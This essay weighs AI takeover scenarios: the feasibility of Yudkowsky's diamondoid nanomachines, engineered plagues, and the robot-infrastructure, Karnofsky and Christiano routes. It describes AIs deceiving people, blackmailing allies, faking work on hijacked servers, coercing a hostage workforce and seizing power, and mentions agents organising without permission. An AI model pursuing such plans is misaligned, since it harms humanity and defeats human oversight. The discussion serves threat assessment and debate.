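In ordinary chemistry, molecules move randomly in a liquid or gas until the right ones collide. Mechanosynthesis means holding a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and pressing it against a chosen spot to make it react there. Diamondoid mechanosynthesis would do this with diamond-like materials, which are stiff enough that the parts shouldn't wobble out of position.

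The word "diamondoid" has caused some confusion. Most chemists use it for a family of hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms form small cages. Adamantane is the simplest member. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology use it for almost any stiff solid with a dense network of strong bonds, including sapphire, which contains no carbon. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's own phrase. titotal traced it to a tweet from September 2021 and found no scientific paper that used it.

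The most serious attempt to develop the method was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. Nearly all its members were theorists. They planned to demonstrate the basic reaction, then build complex structures with it, then run many tools in parallel, and finally make a factory that could build another factory.

titotal works through one of the group's papers, by Mann and colleagues, which simulates the very first step. The tool has to place a dimer, a pair of carbon atoms, on a diamond surface and come away without it. A bricklayer can grip a brick and release it, but at this scale the only way to hold the cargo is to form a chemical bond with it. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand off.

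The proposed tool is a cluster of diamondoid cages. Germanium or silicon atoms replace the carbon atoms at two of the corners, and the dimer is attached to them by bonds that should be a little easier to break than bonds to carbon. Mann and colleagues calculated the energy of each stage with density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons are arranged. They found that the tool is stable alone, but two tools will fuse if their dimers meet. A tool that touches the hydrogen on another's surface will also pull it off and spoil its own tip, so a factory would have to keep its tools well apart.

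Getting the dimer onto the surface is easy. When the tool comes down, the dimer bonds to the diamond as well as to the tool, and the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts (eV). The typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.025 eV, so heat won't break this bond. Pulling the tool away and leaving the dimer behind takes about 5 eV, which a machine can supply by pulling hard enough. But the pull doesn't determine which bonds break. The dimer can also come off the surface with the tool, which takes less energy.

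Mann and colleagues then simulated how the atoms move during the pull. The deposition failed four times in five with the germanium tool and every time with silicon. They considered this good enough for a proof of concept, but not for manufacturing. A later paper from the project reported that a more advanced simulation left the dimer on the surface every time. titotal finds this odd, because the system would always have to end up in the higher-energy state, but doesn't claim to know enough about that kind of simulation to rule it out.

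If the simulated success rates range from 20% to 100%, they are weak evidence of the real rate, which would need to be extremely high in a factory. If a tool laid down the four million atoms of Drexler's assembler arm two at a time and made one mistake in every million placements, the finished arm would still contain about two mistakes. A tool that failed four times in five would need a reliable way to detect each failure, remove the debris and try again.

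### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the collaboration's only experimental team. In 2004 he had published a detailed critique of the plan in a debate with one of its supporters. He asked, among other things, how a tool could find another tool it was supposed to react with. He had also lost count of the experiments that ended when a molecule stuck permanently to the tip instead of moving across the surface. But he approved of the attempt, and the correspondence led to a joint project in 2008.

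Moriarty told titotal by email that his group then spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images from an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by measuring the force on a very fine tip. To place atoms by mechanical force, researchers have to image the surface first, and again afterwards to check whether the atoms are there. As far as titotal could tell, only one other group had ever imaged the diamond surface atom by atom with such a microscope.

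The trouble with diamond was mostly practical. A tip is useful only while the last few atoms on its end are in the right arrangement, and it often loses that arrangement. On silicon, the experimenter can restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing the tip into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms on the end. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also take much more work to prepare than clean, flat silicon, which the experimenter can make by running a current through the sample until it reaches about 1,200 °C and letting it cool.

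After those ten months, the group changed to silicon and did much better. They used the tip to flip surface atoms between two positions. This is mechanosynthesis, because mechanical force changed the chemical bonds, but it added nothing to the surface. titotal found barely any publications on the diamond version after 2013, and the project never placed a dimer. Moriarty said that by 2023 researchers still hadn't used such microscopes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. They pushed, pulled and slid atoms across a surface, as IBM's researchers had done in 1990 when they spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms.

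This is weaker evidence of impossibility than it might appear. One small team gave up after less than a year because diamond was awkward to work with, before it had tried the reaction. Moriarty's judgement also dates from 2023, and the two or three private companies that commenters knew of at the time did not have to publish their results. But the argument for a lower bound needs positive evidence that the step can be done, and almost the only such evidence is the calculations of Mann and colleagues, which conflict with a follow-up.

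Yudkowsky replied under titotal's investigation that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about having no known way to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis. The new term covers far more materials, so it is more likely to describe something an AI could build, but it is also further from the detailed designs that were supposed to make nanotechnology a good example.

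### Is biology held together by "static cling"?

Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, typically take hundreds of kilojoules per mole to break. Hydrogen bonds take about 10, and van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, take about 0.4 to 4. For well over a decade, Yudkowsky has argued that living things are weak because their proteins are held together by weak forces, which he compares to static cling. By this argument, an engineer who used covalent bonds throughout could build something that does what bacteria do but is far tougher.

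titotal objected in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* that biology already runs on covalent bonds. They join the amino acids to one another and the atoms within each amino acid. Weaker forces then hold the folded chain in shape, often with a few covalent sulphur links as well. In one common type of fold, titotal counted roughly nine covalent bonds for every hydrogen bond. If someone heats a protein until it unfolds, it will often fold up again on cooling, because the chain itself is still intact.

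In his reply under the same essay, Yudkowsky says a structure is only as strong as its weakest links, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. This is a good answer for soft flesh and makes the claim about static cling much more defensible than it sounded. He admits it doesn't explain bone. The ionic bonds in bone mineral are about as strong as the carbon bonds in diamond, and he thinks bone is weaker mainly because its crystals are irregular and full of fault lines.

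He also offers a reason why no living thing has diamond bones. Evolution makes one small change at a time and keeps it only if it helps immediately. An organism might need three new enzymes before it could make any diamond, and the first two would be useless alone. An engineer can add all three together. He compares this to the freely rotating wheel. He knows of only three cases in which one evolved, though two of them, a bacterium's propeller and the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, are extremely useful. This is a decent reason to think that better molecular machines are possible, but it doesn't show that they are easy to build.

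Several commenters pointed out that diamond resists steady pressure and scratching better than bone does, but ordinary diamond is brittle, so bone is more likely to survive a sudden blow. Yudkowsky said he hadn't expected this and that it changed his view of which metaphors were fair. Others replied that some kinds of diamond are much tougher, including carbonado, a natural form made of tiny crystals at random angles, and a laboratory-made form that is much tougher than bone. A physicist in the discussion thought that the best possible carbon composite would outperform bone, teeth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten. Covalent bonds are a hundred or more times as strong as van der Waals bonds, so if the physicist's estimate is right, the comparison with static cling exaggerates the advantage over biology's toughest materials by at least a factor of ten.

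Weak bonds can be useful, too. An enzyme uses weak forces to hold two molecules in place while they react, then releases the product. The germanium tool held its cargo too tightly to release it reliably. Nobody knows how to make a diamondoid machine, mainly because of the same strong bonds that would make it formidable.

### Sunlight, carbon dioxide and copying time

The finished machines are supposed to copy themselves using only sunlight and air. Bacteria and algae show that microscopic things can copy themselves, and algae do it with sunlight and carbon dioxide. A diamondoid machine would need more energy to do the same, because turning one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) into diamond and oxygen takes about 390 kilojoules.

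On LessWrong, one commenter used that figure to argue that a fast takeover by such machines was impossible. The commenter assumed that the atmosphere contains 10<sup>20</sup> moles of carbon dioxide and that the Earth receives 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, and concluded that converting even 1% of the atmosphere would take thousands of years. Another commenter redid the calculation, rounding the energy up to 10<sup>26</sup> joules, and got thirty years for all the carbon dioxide. Without the rounding, the first commenter's numbers give an energy of 390,000 × 10<sup>20</sup> = 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> joules and a time of about twelve years.

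The larger mistake is in the starting figure of 10<sup>20</sup> moles, which is roughly the amount of gas in the whole atmosphere (about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> moles). Only about 430 of every million molecules in the air are carbon dioxide, which comes to 7.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> moles.

| | With 10<sup>20</sup> moles | With the correct amount |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to convert all the carbon dioxide | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> joules | 3.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules |
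| Time with all the Earth's sunlight | about 12 years | about 3.5 days |
| Time for 1% of it | about 6 weeks | about 50 minutes |

The answer shrinks by a factor of 1,300. It is still far too optimistic because it assumes the machines capture all the sunlight and waste none of it, which they could never do. If they covered enough of the Earth to catch 1% of the light and stored a tenth of what they caught, the whole job would take nine or ten years, and 1% of the job would take about five weeks.

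But Yudkowsky's scenario needs far less diamond than that. A solid diamond cube a thousandth of a millimetre on each side is about the size of a bacterium, and making it from carbon dioxide takes at least 1.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> joules. Averaged over day and night, about 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> watts of sunlight fall on one face of the cube. If a machine that size could use a tenth of that power, it would collect enough energy to copy itself in a little over an hour and a half. If copying took a hundred times the minimum energy, it would need about a week. A billion such cubes for each of the eight billion people alive would weigh around 28 tonnes in total.

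The energy calculation therefore doesn't rule the scenario out, but it doesn't support it much either, since it would give a favorable result for any small object that could build itself out of air. Nobody has designed such an object in enough detail to say how it would collect carbon from such a dilute source, power its tools and keep them from fusing while sealing them off from the air, which would ruin them.

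Spreading is the easiest link to believe, given a working machine. A solid diamond particle of that size falls only about ten metres a day in still air, so the wind could carry it a very long way. The machine would also have to survive in the bloodstream and act on a timer, and neither can be tested yet because no such machine exists.

### Insight or experiments

titotal guessed that at the 2023 rate of research, molecular nanotechnology was at least sixty years away, if it ever came. That estimate deliberately left out an explosive improvement in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that it therefore missed the point. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. The two of them then exchanged probabilities.

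| | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying diamondoid factory is physically possible | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Something of the kind is possible in some material | about 95% | above 95% |
| A million superintelligences build one within a few years | about 50%, but about 5% for diamondoid | probably not |

The two estimates in the second row agree less than they appear to, because they are for different things. Kokotajlo's 95% is for a factory "dramatically more impressive" and easier to program than ordinary life, while titotal's is for anything that copies itself and is more impressive than bacteria and viruses. titotal had no idea how much more impressive it could be. Both give a higher probability to "some material" than to diamondoid, as they should, since diamondoid is one such material. Neither had much basis for the exact numbers, as Kokotajlo acknowledged.

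The last row shows that neither of them expected much from diamondoid itself. Kokotajlo thought a diamondoid factory was probably possible but would take far more work than something good enough made from another material. Someone who gives superintelligent nanotechnology a 50% chance may therefore still think its most famous example is very unlikely.

Their most useful disagreement was about what would slow the AIs down. Kokotajlo says the work requires brilliant ideas, experiments and computing power. He argues that a million superintelligences would have plenty of ideas, so the limit would be either experiments or computing power, though he isn't sure which. He doesn't know how much of either is necessary, so his estimate spans many powers of ten. He thinks there is a fair chance that the AIs could do enough research, since they could do vastly more than humans have done so far.

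titotal expects experiments to be the limit. If the AIs rely on people in laboratories, the work goes at human speed, and if they want to replace the people, they first have to build an automated laboratory, which also takes people and probably more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that humans could simply act as the AIs' hands, and that with a whole obedient nation to help, a specialised laboratory might take a year or two. titotal asked whether nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world. By then they were discussing a much larger and more visible project than an unwitting stranger with a beaker.

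The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company, who joined the discussion on LessWrong, took a stronger position than titotal. He argued that simulating these reactions accurately enough requires methods whose computation grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a system ten times larger needs ten million times as much. Less demanding methods grow with the third or fourth power, but their errors can exceed the energy differences that determine which bond breaks. He said that simulations of this kind had given precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. He also argued that an AI could not learn a shortcut as AlphaFold 2 did, because there is no Protein Data Bank for diamondoid machinery. He compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back, which a billion years of thought wouldn't reveal.

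The comparison with fingers goes too far, because physicists already know the equations that govern these reactions. Computing the answer from them takes a great deal of computing power, but AlphaFold 2 has shown that such demanding problems sometimes have approximations that need much less. A clever designer could also avoid the reactions that are hardest to predict. The founder said that engineers can use much less demanding methods for parts that are large, rigid and slow, since their movements are unlikely to make or break bonds. Another commenter imagined ten thousand of the best human engineers thinking for a billion years with almost no experiments, and gave them about a 40% chance of success, while the founder gave them no chance.

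Still, thinking can't replace every experiment. Moriarty's group was defeated on diamond by the state of a few atoms at the end of a particular tip, which they couldn't have predicted from any theory. They had to check the tip, repair it and check again. A superintelligence would surely choose a better material and lose less time, but it would need instruments and someone or something to operate them. Kokotajlo's million AIs with a cooperative nation would have both. The AI in Yudkowsky's story has only a mail-order protein company and a stranger with a beaker, and it has to use them to build a working nanofactory before it can observe anything for itself.

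## Engineered pathogens and other substitutes for nanotechnology

Many writers avoid the problems with nanomachines by replacing them with a disease. Nobody has to prove that microscopic things can copy themselves, spread and kill on a huge scale, because germs already do. The Black Death, a natural plague, killed at least a third of the people in Europe. This establishes premise 1 of the lower-bound argument, at least for a catastrophic plague. The remaining questions are whether an AI could cause one and whether that would amount to a takeover.

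Using a pandemic as the example also avoids the dispute over Drexler's nanotechnology. A commenter on titotal's essay about covalent bonds advised Yudkowsky not to rest his main example on one side of a fierce dispute about future technology. The commenter had also found that a pandemic sounded less like science fiction to people, though this was based on fewer than ten people.

### What AI models can do in biology

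In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others signed an open letter expressing concern about the risk of AI-derived bioweapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, was calmer. Its August report calls the danger potentially catastrophic but manageable and sets out nine ways to reduce it, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

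The best-known experiment on whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work in biology, a 2025 study by Active Site, found that they didn't. One explanation was that such work depends on practical skill, which nobody can learn from text. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, which is a simpler explanation. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a current model, although practical skill presumably still matters.

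Most of this concerns people using AI to do harm on a scale far below a takeover. The researchers Axios cites call an event catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, about one in 8,000 worldwide, or does $100 billion of damage.

### Catastrophe and extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

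The RAND team found no way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team expects some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough either. But some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though the team couldn't say what AI would contribute to it.

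The result for pathogens was less clear. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, a disease would have to kill 99.99995% of humanity. However deadly it was, eight million people would survive if it never reached one person in a thousand. Vermeer thinks an attacker probably could achieve almost total lethality, and that the main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once the plague began. An AI would have to find and kill those people separately. The report is inconclusive on whether extinction by this route is likely, but states that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

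In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues that RAND should have asked whether an AI could take control, rather than whether it could kill everyone. Conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The group also objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

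This criticism is fair if the subject is takeover, which doesn't require anyone to die. But Rotterdam is weak evidence of how little force an AI would need. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb another city, and the occupation ended five years later. A plague can't win a war unless someone can give orders afterwards. Covid-19 killed far more than 0.01% of the world's population, and nobody gained control of the survivors.

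### Keeping the power on

RAND's team listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without them. The last is a serious obstacle in the pathogen scenario because, once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", as The Sociable quotes the report.

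In Yudkowsky's story, nanomachines kill human workers and also replace them, while a plague would only kill them. When a commenter on titotal's essay suggested that pandemics would be a better example, Yudkowsky answered that they "aren't a locally valid substitute step" in his argument, because an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the humans who keep its computers turned on.

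He suggested algae instead. They are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and an AI might be able to repurpose them to build the hardware it runs on. Unlike diamondoid bacteria, algae already exist. But nobody knows how to make them build a computer, so the argument still relies on unproven engineering.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined what would happen if an AI killed everyone on Earth in the same second, and concluded that the AI would probably doom itself too. People run the power plants and replace broken parts. The graphics processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each stage depends on a few companies that are far apart, and much of what their engineers know has never been written down. Rival companies have struggled to reproduce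 that knowledge, even with their own engineers.

AI Impacts argues that although a superintelligence might work all this out for itself, it couldn't be confident of success without practice, which would be hard to hide. People may be unable to tell whether an AI is lying about its goals, but they would probably notice if it started making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid. Robots with good hands wouldn't settle the matter either, because work such as repairing a turbine also takes skills that most people lack.

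The argument gives an AI a reason to wait, but that reason wouldn't stop an AI that misjudges its own abilities or doesn't care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts this and notes that some humans commit murder-suicide. An AI with no long-term plans would have less to lose, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

A reader complained that the piece contains no attempt to solve the AI's problems from the AI's point of view, and so leaves out some obvious partial solutions, several of which other people have proposed.

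### Hostages, scavengers and a captured state

One proposal is for the AI to keep some people alive. The commenter who had tried pandemic scenarios on a handful of listeners imagined an AI that controls a scarce medicine, which holds the disease off without curing it. To get it, a small, carefully chosen workforce would have to maintain the AI's hardware and build better hardware, while everyone else died. People have run mines and factories with forced labour before, so the idea isn't absurd. But the AI would need people with the right skills, and AI Impacts points out that these skills are scattered across the world and that winning over everyone who has them is much harder than winning over a small group of the AI's choosing. Nobody seems to have estimated how small the workforce could be.

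In a separate debate, a commenter imagined that all humans drop dead and leave one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, on a chip connected to a solar panel. The AI uses two remote-controlled robots to scavenge more chips and panels and to build more robots from spare parts. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can work for thirty years, and the commenter thought that processors could last for decades if the robots kept them cool and clean. Eventually the copies would make new chips. With no competitors, they could use machines too slow and simple for any company to bother with.

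The commenter's opponent had predicted that such an AI would fail within weeks because the power grid would collapse. The opponent then realised that the solar panel didn't need a grid, and agreed that the AI could rebuild, "painfully and slowly".

The speed at which the robots reproduce makes a great difference. If they doubled in number every year, the original two would become a billion in 29 years, just before the solar panels wore out. If doubling took three years, there would be only about 2,000 after thirty years. The story also assumes that a single chip can run a mind as good as von Neumann's, and that nobody is left to interfere. If a plague spared even one person in ten thousand, 800,000 people would be left to compete with the robots for solar panels.

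An AI would do much better if people had already built the robots. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a scenario in which private companies have fleets of robots by 2029 that mine and manufacture enough to produce more robots. The leaders of a robotics company at war with governments release a plague only after that. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* has the same order of events, except that the AI itself attacks. Having the robots first almost entirely removes the AI Impacts objection, but it assumes that people will have built an economy that can run without them.

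*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, describes an AI that builds this infrastructure inside one country. The scenario is set in a world where nanotechnology doesn't work and no AI can be vastly cleverer than humans. The AI takes power through human puppets, perhaps by advising a winning candidate or with the help of a staged coup. It then spends about a year building robots that build more robots, and chip factories are the main difficulty. When it no longer needs people, it attacks the rest of the world.

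The author says that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world's, and admits that hiding it could be difficult. This understates the problem, because if a country multiplied its industrial output within a year, the growth would show up in satellite images and trade figures. The target may be too high, though. A commenter in the covalent bond discussion pointed out that most of today's economy exists to feed, house, treat and entertain human beings, and an AI could drop all of that. An AI that needed only power, chips and repairs might get by with a much smaller economy, which would be easier to hide, but nobody knows how much smaller it could be.

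### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who has directed a large part of the charitable funding for work on AI risk, tried to make the case for AI takeover without relying on superintelligence or exotic technology. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that each AI is only about as capable as a skilled human who works remotely, and argues that the danger comes from how many there would be.

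His estimate rests on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations to train, and then needs 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second to run. The computers that trained it could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. They could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money and rent more computers, and their numbers might soon reach billions.

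Karnofsky admits that if everyone realised what was happening, they could switch the computers off by attacking the few places that house most of the servers. So his AIs need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can operate safely. They might persuade or blackmail human allies into buying one, or take over a company's servers and fake the work the company expects. From there they could build up robots and weapons until they could defeat everyone else.

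This version is easier to believe in one respect. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs enslave or contain us, so the AIs could leave people alive to run the power plants for as long as that was useful, and wouldn't have to be self-sufficient as soon as they won.

In return, the AIs have to cooperate. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that people keep building AIs that band together against humans, and leaves the reasons for later essays. When critics suggest that AIs owned by rival companies and governments would keep one another in check, he answers that this won't help if the AIs are all on the same side. That is true, but the dispute is mostly about whether they would be. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did organise without permission, but they all came from one company. Nobody has seen AIs from rival developers unite against their owners.

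### Losing control without a battle

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tells a two-part story in which failure comes from AIs that people have put to work throughout society. He thinks this is more likely than a single malicious AI taking its makers by surprise.

In the first part, humanity goes out "with a whimper". Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure. It is easier to train an AI to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train it to make investors feel influential than to give them influence. At first people notice and fix measures that go wrong. As the world becomes more complicated, they have to hand that job to AIs too, which pursue measurable goals of their own. Many people really do get richer for a while. People may never all agree that something has gone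 wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

The second part ends "with a bang". Some of the AIs that do well in training may do so because they want influence, and good behaviour is the best way to get it. They remain useful until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures, and the AIs no longer have a reason to behave. The change could also be less dramatic, with a general giving an order that nobody carries out.

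Christiano argues that things probably won't go well if training keeps producing AIs that seek influence and people can't weed them out. He doesn't commit to a particular version of the ending because, he writes, "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

One commenter doubted that the AIs would ever turn against humans, because those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and might police the others. The commenter added that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might not recover, but that doesn't make it likely. Another replied that something similar did happen in early twentieth-century China, when many military commanders became warlords without any grand shared plan. The example shows that a breakdown can spread without a conspiracy, but this one began with a collapsing state, and the warlords spent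 much of their time fighting one another.

The researcher Carl Shulman had a different objection, that Christiano's wording hides the violence. A journalist at Vox had read the essay as a story about humans becoming irrelevant, without robot armies. Shulman said readers should know that AIs would end up controlling military force that humanity couldn't overcome. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the second half of his scenario. But he expected people to have lost control before a robot army could beat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to lose than in a straightforward war.

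Critch and Tsimerman describe the gradual version through to its end. In their account, robots become the main producers and consumers, and some gain legal rights. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops. Most people eventually starve, though nobody set out to kill them. Here too, a self-sufficient robot economy comes first, but humans build it openly because each step is profitable.

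### Modest assumptions and strong conclusions

Takeover scenarios that don't rely on nanotechnology usually require an additional assumption about the world. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario requires an extraordinarily capable AI but hardly anything else. Karnofsky's requires hundreds of millions of AIs already at work, and Christiano's requires a society that can't function without them.

This limits how widely premise 4 applies, since it only compares AIs that start from the same position. A smarter AI could make better use of whatever robots exist, and might persuade people to build more. But if there are hardly any robots now, we can't infer what the smarter AI could do this year from a story set in a world full of them.

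A takeover route that assumes less about technology is a safer lower bound, because fewer people can reasonably deny that an AI could follow it, but it supports a weaker or slower takeover. If nanomachines could kill everyone within a second, the only defence would be to stop anyone from building the AI. A takeover that requires ten years of robot factories gives governments ten years to pass laws, keep weapons under human command and limit what AIs may own, though they might not use the time well. Christiano's "whimper" scenario is frightening largely because every step looks profitable and no particular year looks like the time to stop.

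Slower routes aren't necessarily less likely. Companies have commercial reasons to build robots and let AIs make decisions, whereas very few people have a reason to mix unlabelled proteins. But these routes only support the claim that humanity could lose control after years of handing it over. Someone who thinks that one AI with an internet connection could kill everybody before anyone noticed still has to explain how it would keep its computers running afterwards.

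## Which details carry the argument

Suppose chemists proved that nobody could build a diamondoid bacterium. Some critics would conclude that AI can't destroy us, and others that one plan for doing so wouldn't work. Yudkowsky would reply that the plan was only an example. They could all accept the chemistry and still disagree, because they differ on what the example was meant to show.

### Ridicule and missing evidence

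The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movements where much of the concern about AI risk began, has called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous", as titotal reports. Torres explains the objection at length in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023), quoting both Bostrom's insect-like robots and Yudkowsky's bacteria. The article also describes Yudkowsky's idea that an AI could release a seemingly harmless cold that alters people's brains, so that a tone of a certain pitch makes them very suggestible. Torres asks whether any of this makes sense or sounds like "utter madness".

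How a claim sounds is weak evidence of whether it is true. But Torres also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that nobody has given a plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone. Torres considers two replies. One is that a superintelligence's technology would look like magic to us, as a smartphone would to a Neanderthal. Torres answers that once we allow magic, we can suppose any outcome, including one where the AI doesn't destroy us. The other reply is that even a tiny chance of extinction is worth worrying about. By that reasoning, Torres says, you should never sneeze again if someone warns you that your next sneeze will blow up the universe.

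The first answer goes too far, since an amateur who can't follow Stockfish's moves can still predict who will win. The second is good, at least against people who worry only because the stakes are high.

In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Truthdig, 2025), a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres agrees with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", though Torres doesn't think we are anywhere close to building one. Torres reasons that such a system could outmanoeuvre us in every important way and might destroy us as a side effect, much as we destroy ant colonies when we pave a road. This is close to the defenders' own argument, and Torres makes it without describing any weapon. Torres's agreement doesn't make the argument correct, but it shows that a person can find the nanomachines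 ridiculous and still accept the general claim.

### One method under examination

titotal makes a much narrower claim. When a reader complained that the investigation of diamondoid bacteria didn't engage with the concern about AI, titotal answered that it had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole and had examined one method that Yudkowsky proposed. It concludes that nanomachinery wouldn't be an effective plan for humanity's enemies, "at least as things currently stand".

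The reader wanted evidence of physical limits, which can rule out some plans for any mind. We can be confident, for example, that an AI won't crash the moon into the Earth. Proof that a whole class of tiny machines could never get enough energy to build themselves would also limit a superintelligence. A list of the difficulties that human laboratories ran into doesn't limit it in the same way. Another reader defended titotal by arguing that those difficulties are the only detailed evidence anyone has, while the problems an AI would meet are hypothetical. Both points seem right, because the laboratory difficulties are the best evidence available but don't establish as much as a physical limit would.

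One of titotal's conclusions extends beyond diamond. If anyone tried to build such machines, titotal argues, people would stand "a very good chance of detecting and stopping them", provided they looked, because the work would need laboratories, deliveries and staff. Many other technologies would need these too. The argument is that the work would be hard to hide, which could be correct even if the machines are possible.

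### Critics who want a mechanism

Other critics, including Torres in 2023, say that the general claim has no support until someone describes a way for an AI to win that would actually work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a milder, academic version of this complaint. It says that people mostly describe extinction risk in "comparatively vague and a priori terms", without concrete steps from what AI can do now to a catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that there is "no standard argument to respond to", which makes it hard to know what a critic has to refute.

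One commenter on LessWrong objected to the idea that an AI without nanotechnology might use something we haven't thought of. By the same reasoning, the commenter said, we should worry about aliens, who might also be hiding or using methods we can't detect. Another commenter replied that anyone who wants us to fear aliens has to give some reason to expect them. We do have a reason to expect a superintelligence, since companies are trying to build one. But this only helps to show that such an AI might exist, and the critics were asking whether it could defeat us.

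Kraus treats that question as open. He points out that "intelligence is not the same as power" and that Sable is far from guaranteed to get past one obstacle after another. He also expects a superintelligence to face other highly capable AIs as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on its side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus replies that aligning them (getting an AI's goals to match what its makers intend) may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and may not have to be perfect to prevent them from all conspiring together.

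### The reply that the details don't matter

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the arguments in Part I of the book "ultimately carry the case, as opposed to the story details". They compare the details of the future to the weather a month from now, which nobody can forecast, but argue that an outcome is still predictable if almost every path leads to it. They say ten or a hundred stories would have made the point better, but they had room for only one. They invite anyone who isn't persuaded to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

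The challenge is fair, because an optimist's story needs scrutiny too. But critics dispute how powerful the AI would be, so the book needs an argument about power that doesn't depend on Sable, and it has one. In Kraus's summary, a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than we do, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that nobody can anticipate, and we would be like a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. Like the chess comparison, this argument assumes that the AI starts with strong enough forces, and the stories are mostly about how it gets them.

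Yudkowsky's later statement is compatible with *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that the lower bounds on nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point". Those bounds can be sufficient to support the argument without being necessary to it. If they turn out to be wrong, though, someone should check that the argument does have other support.

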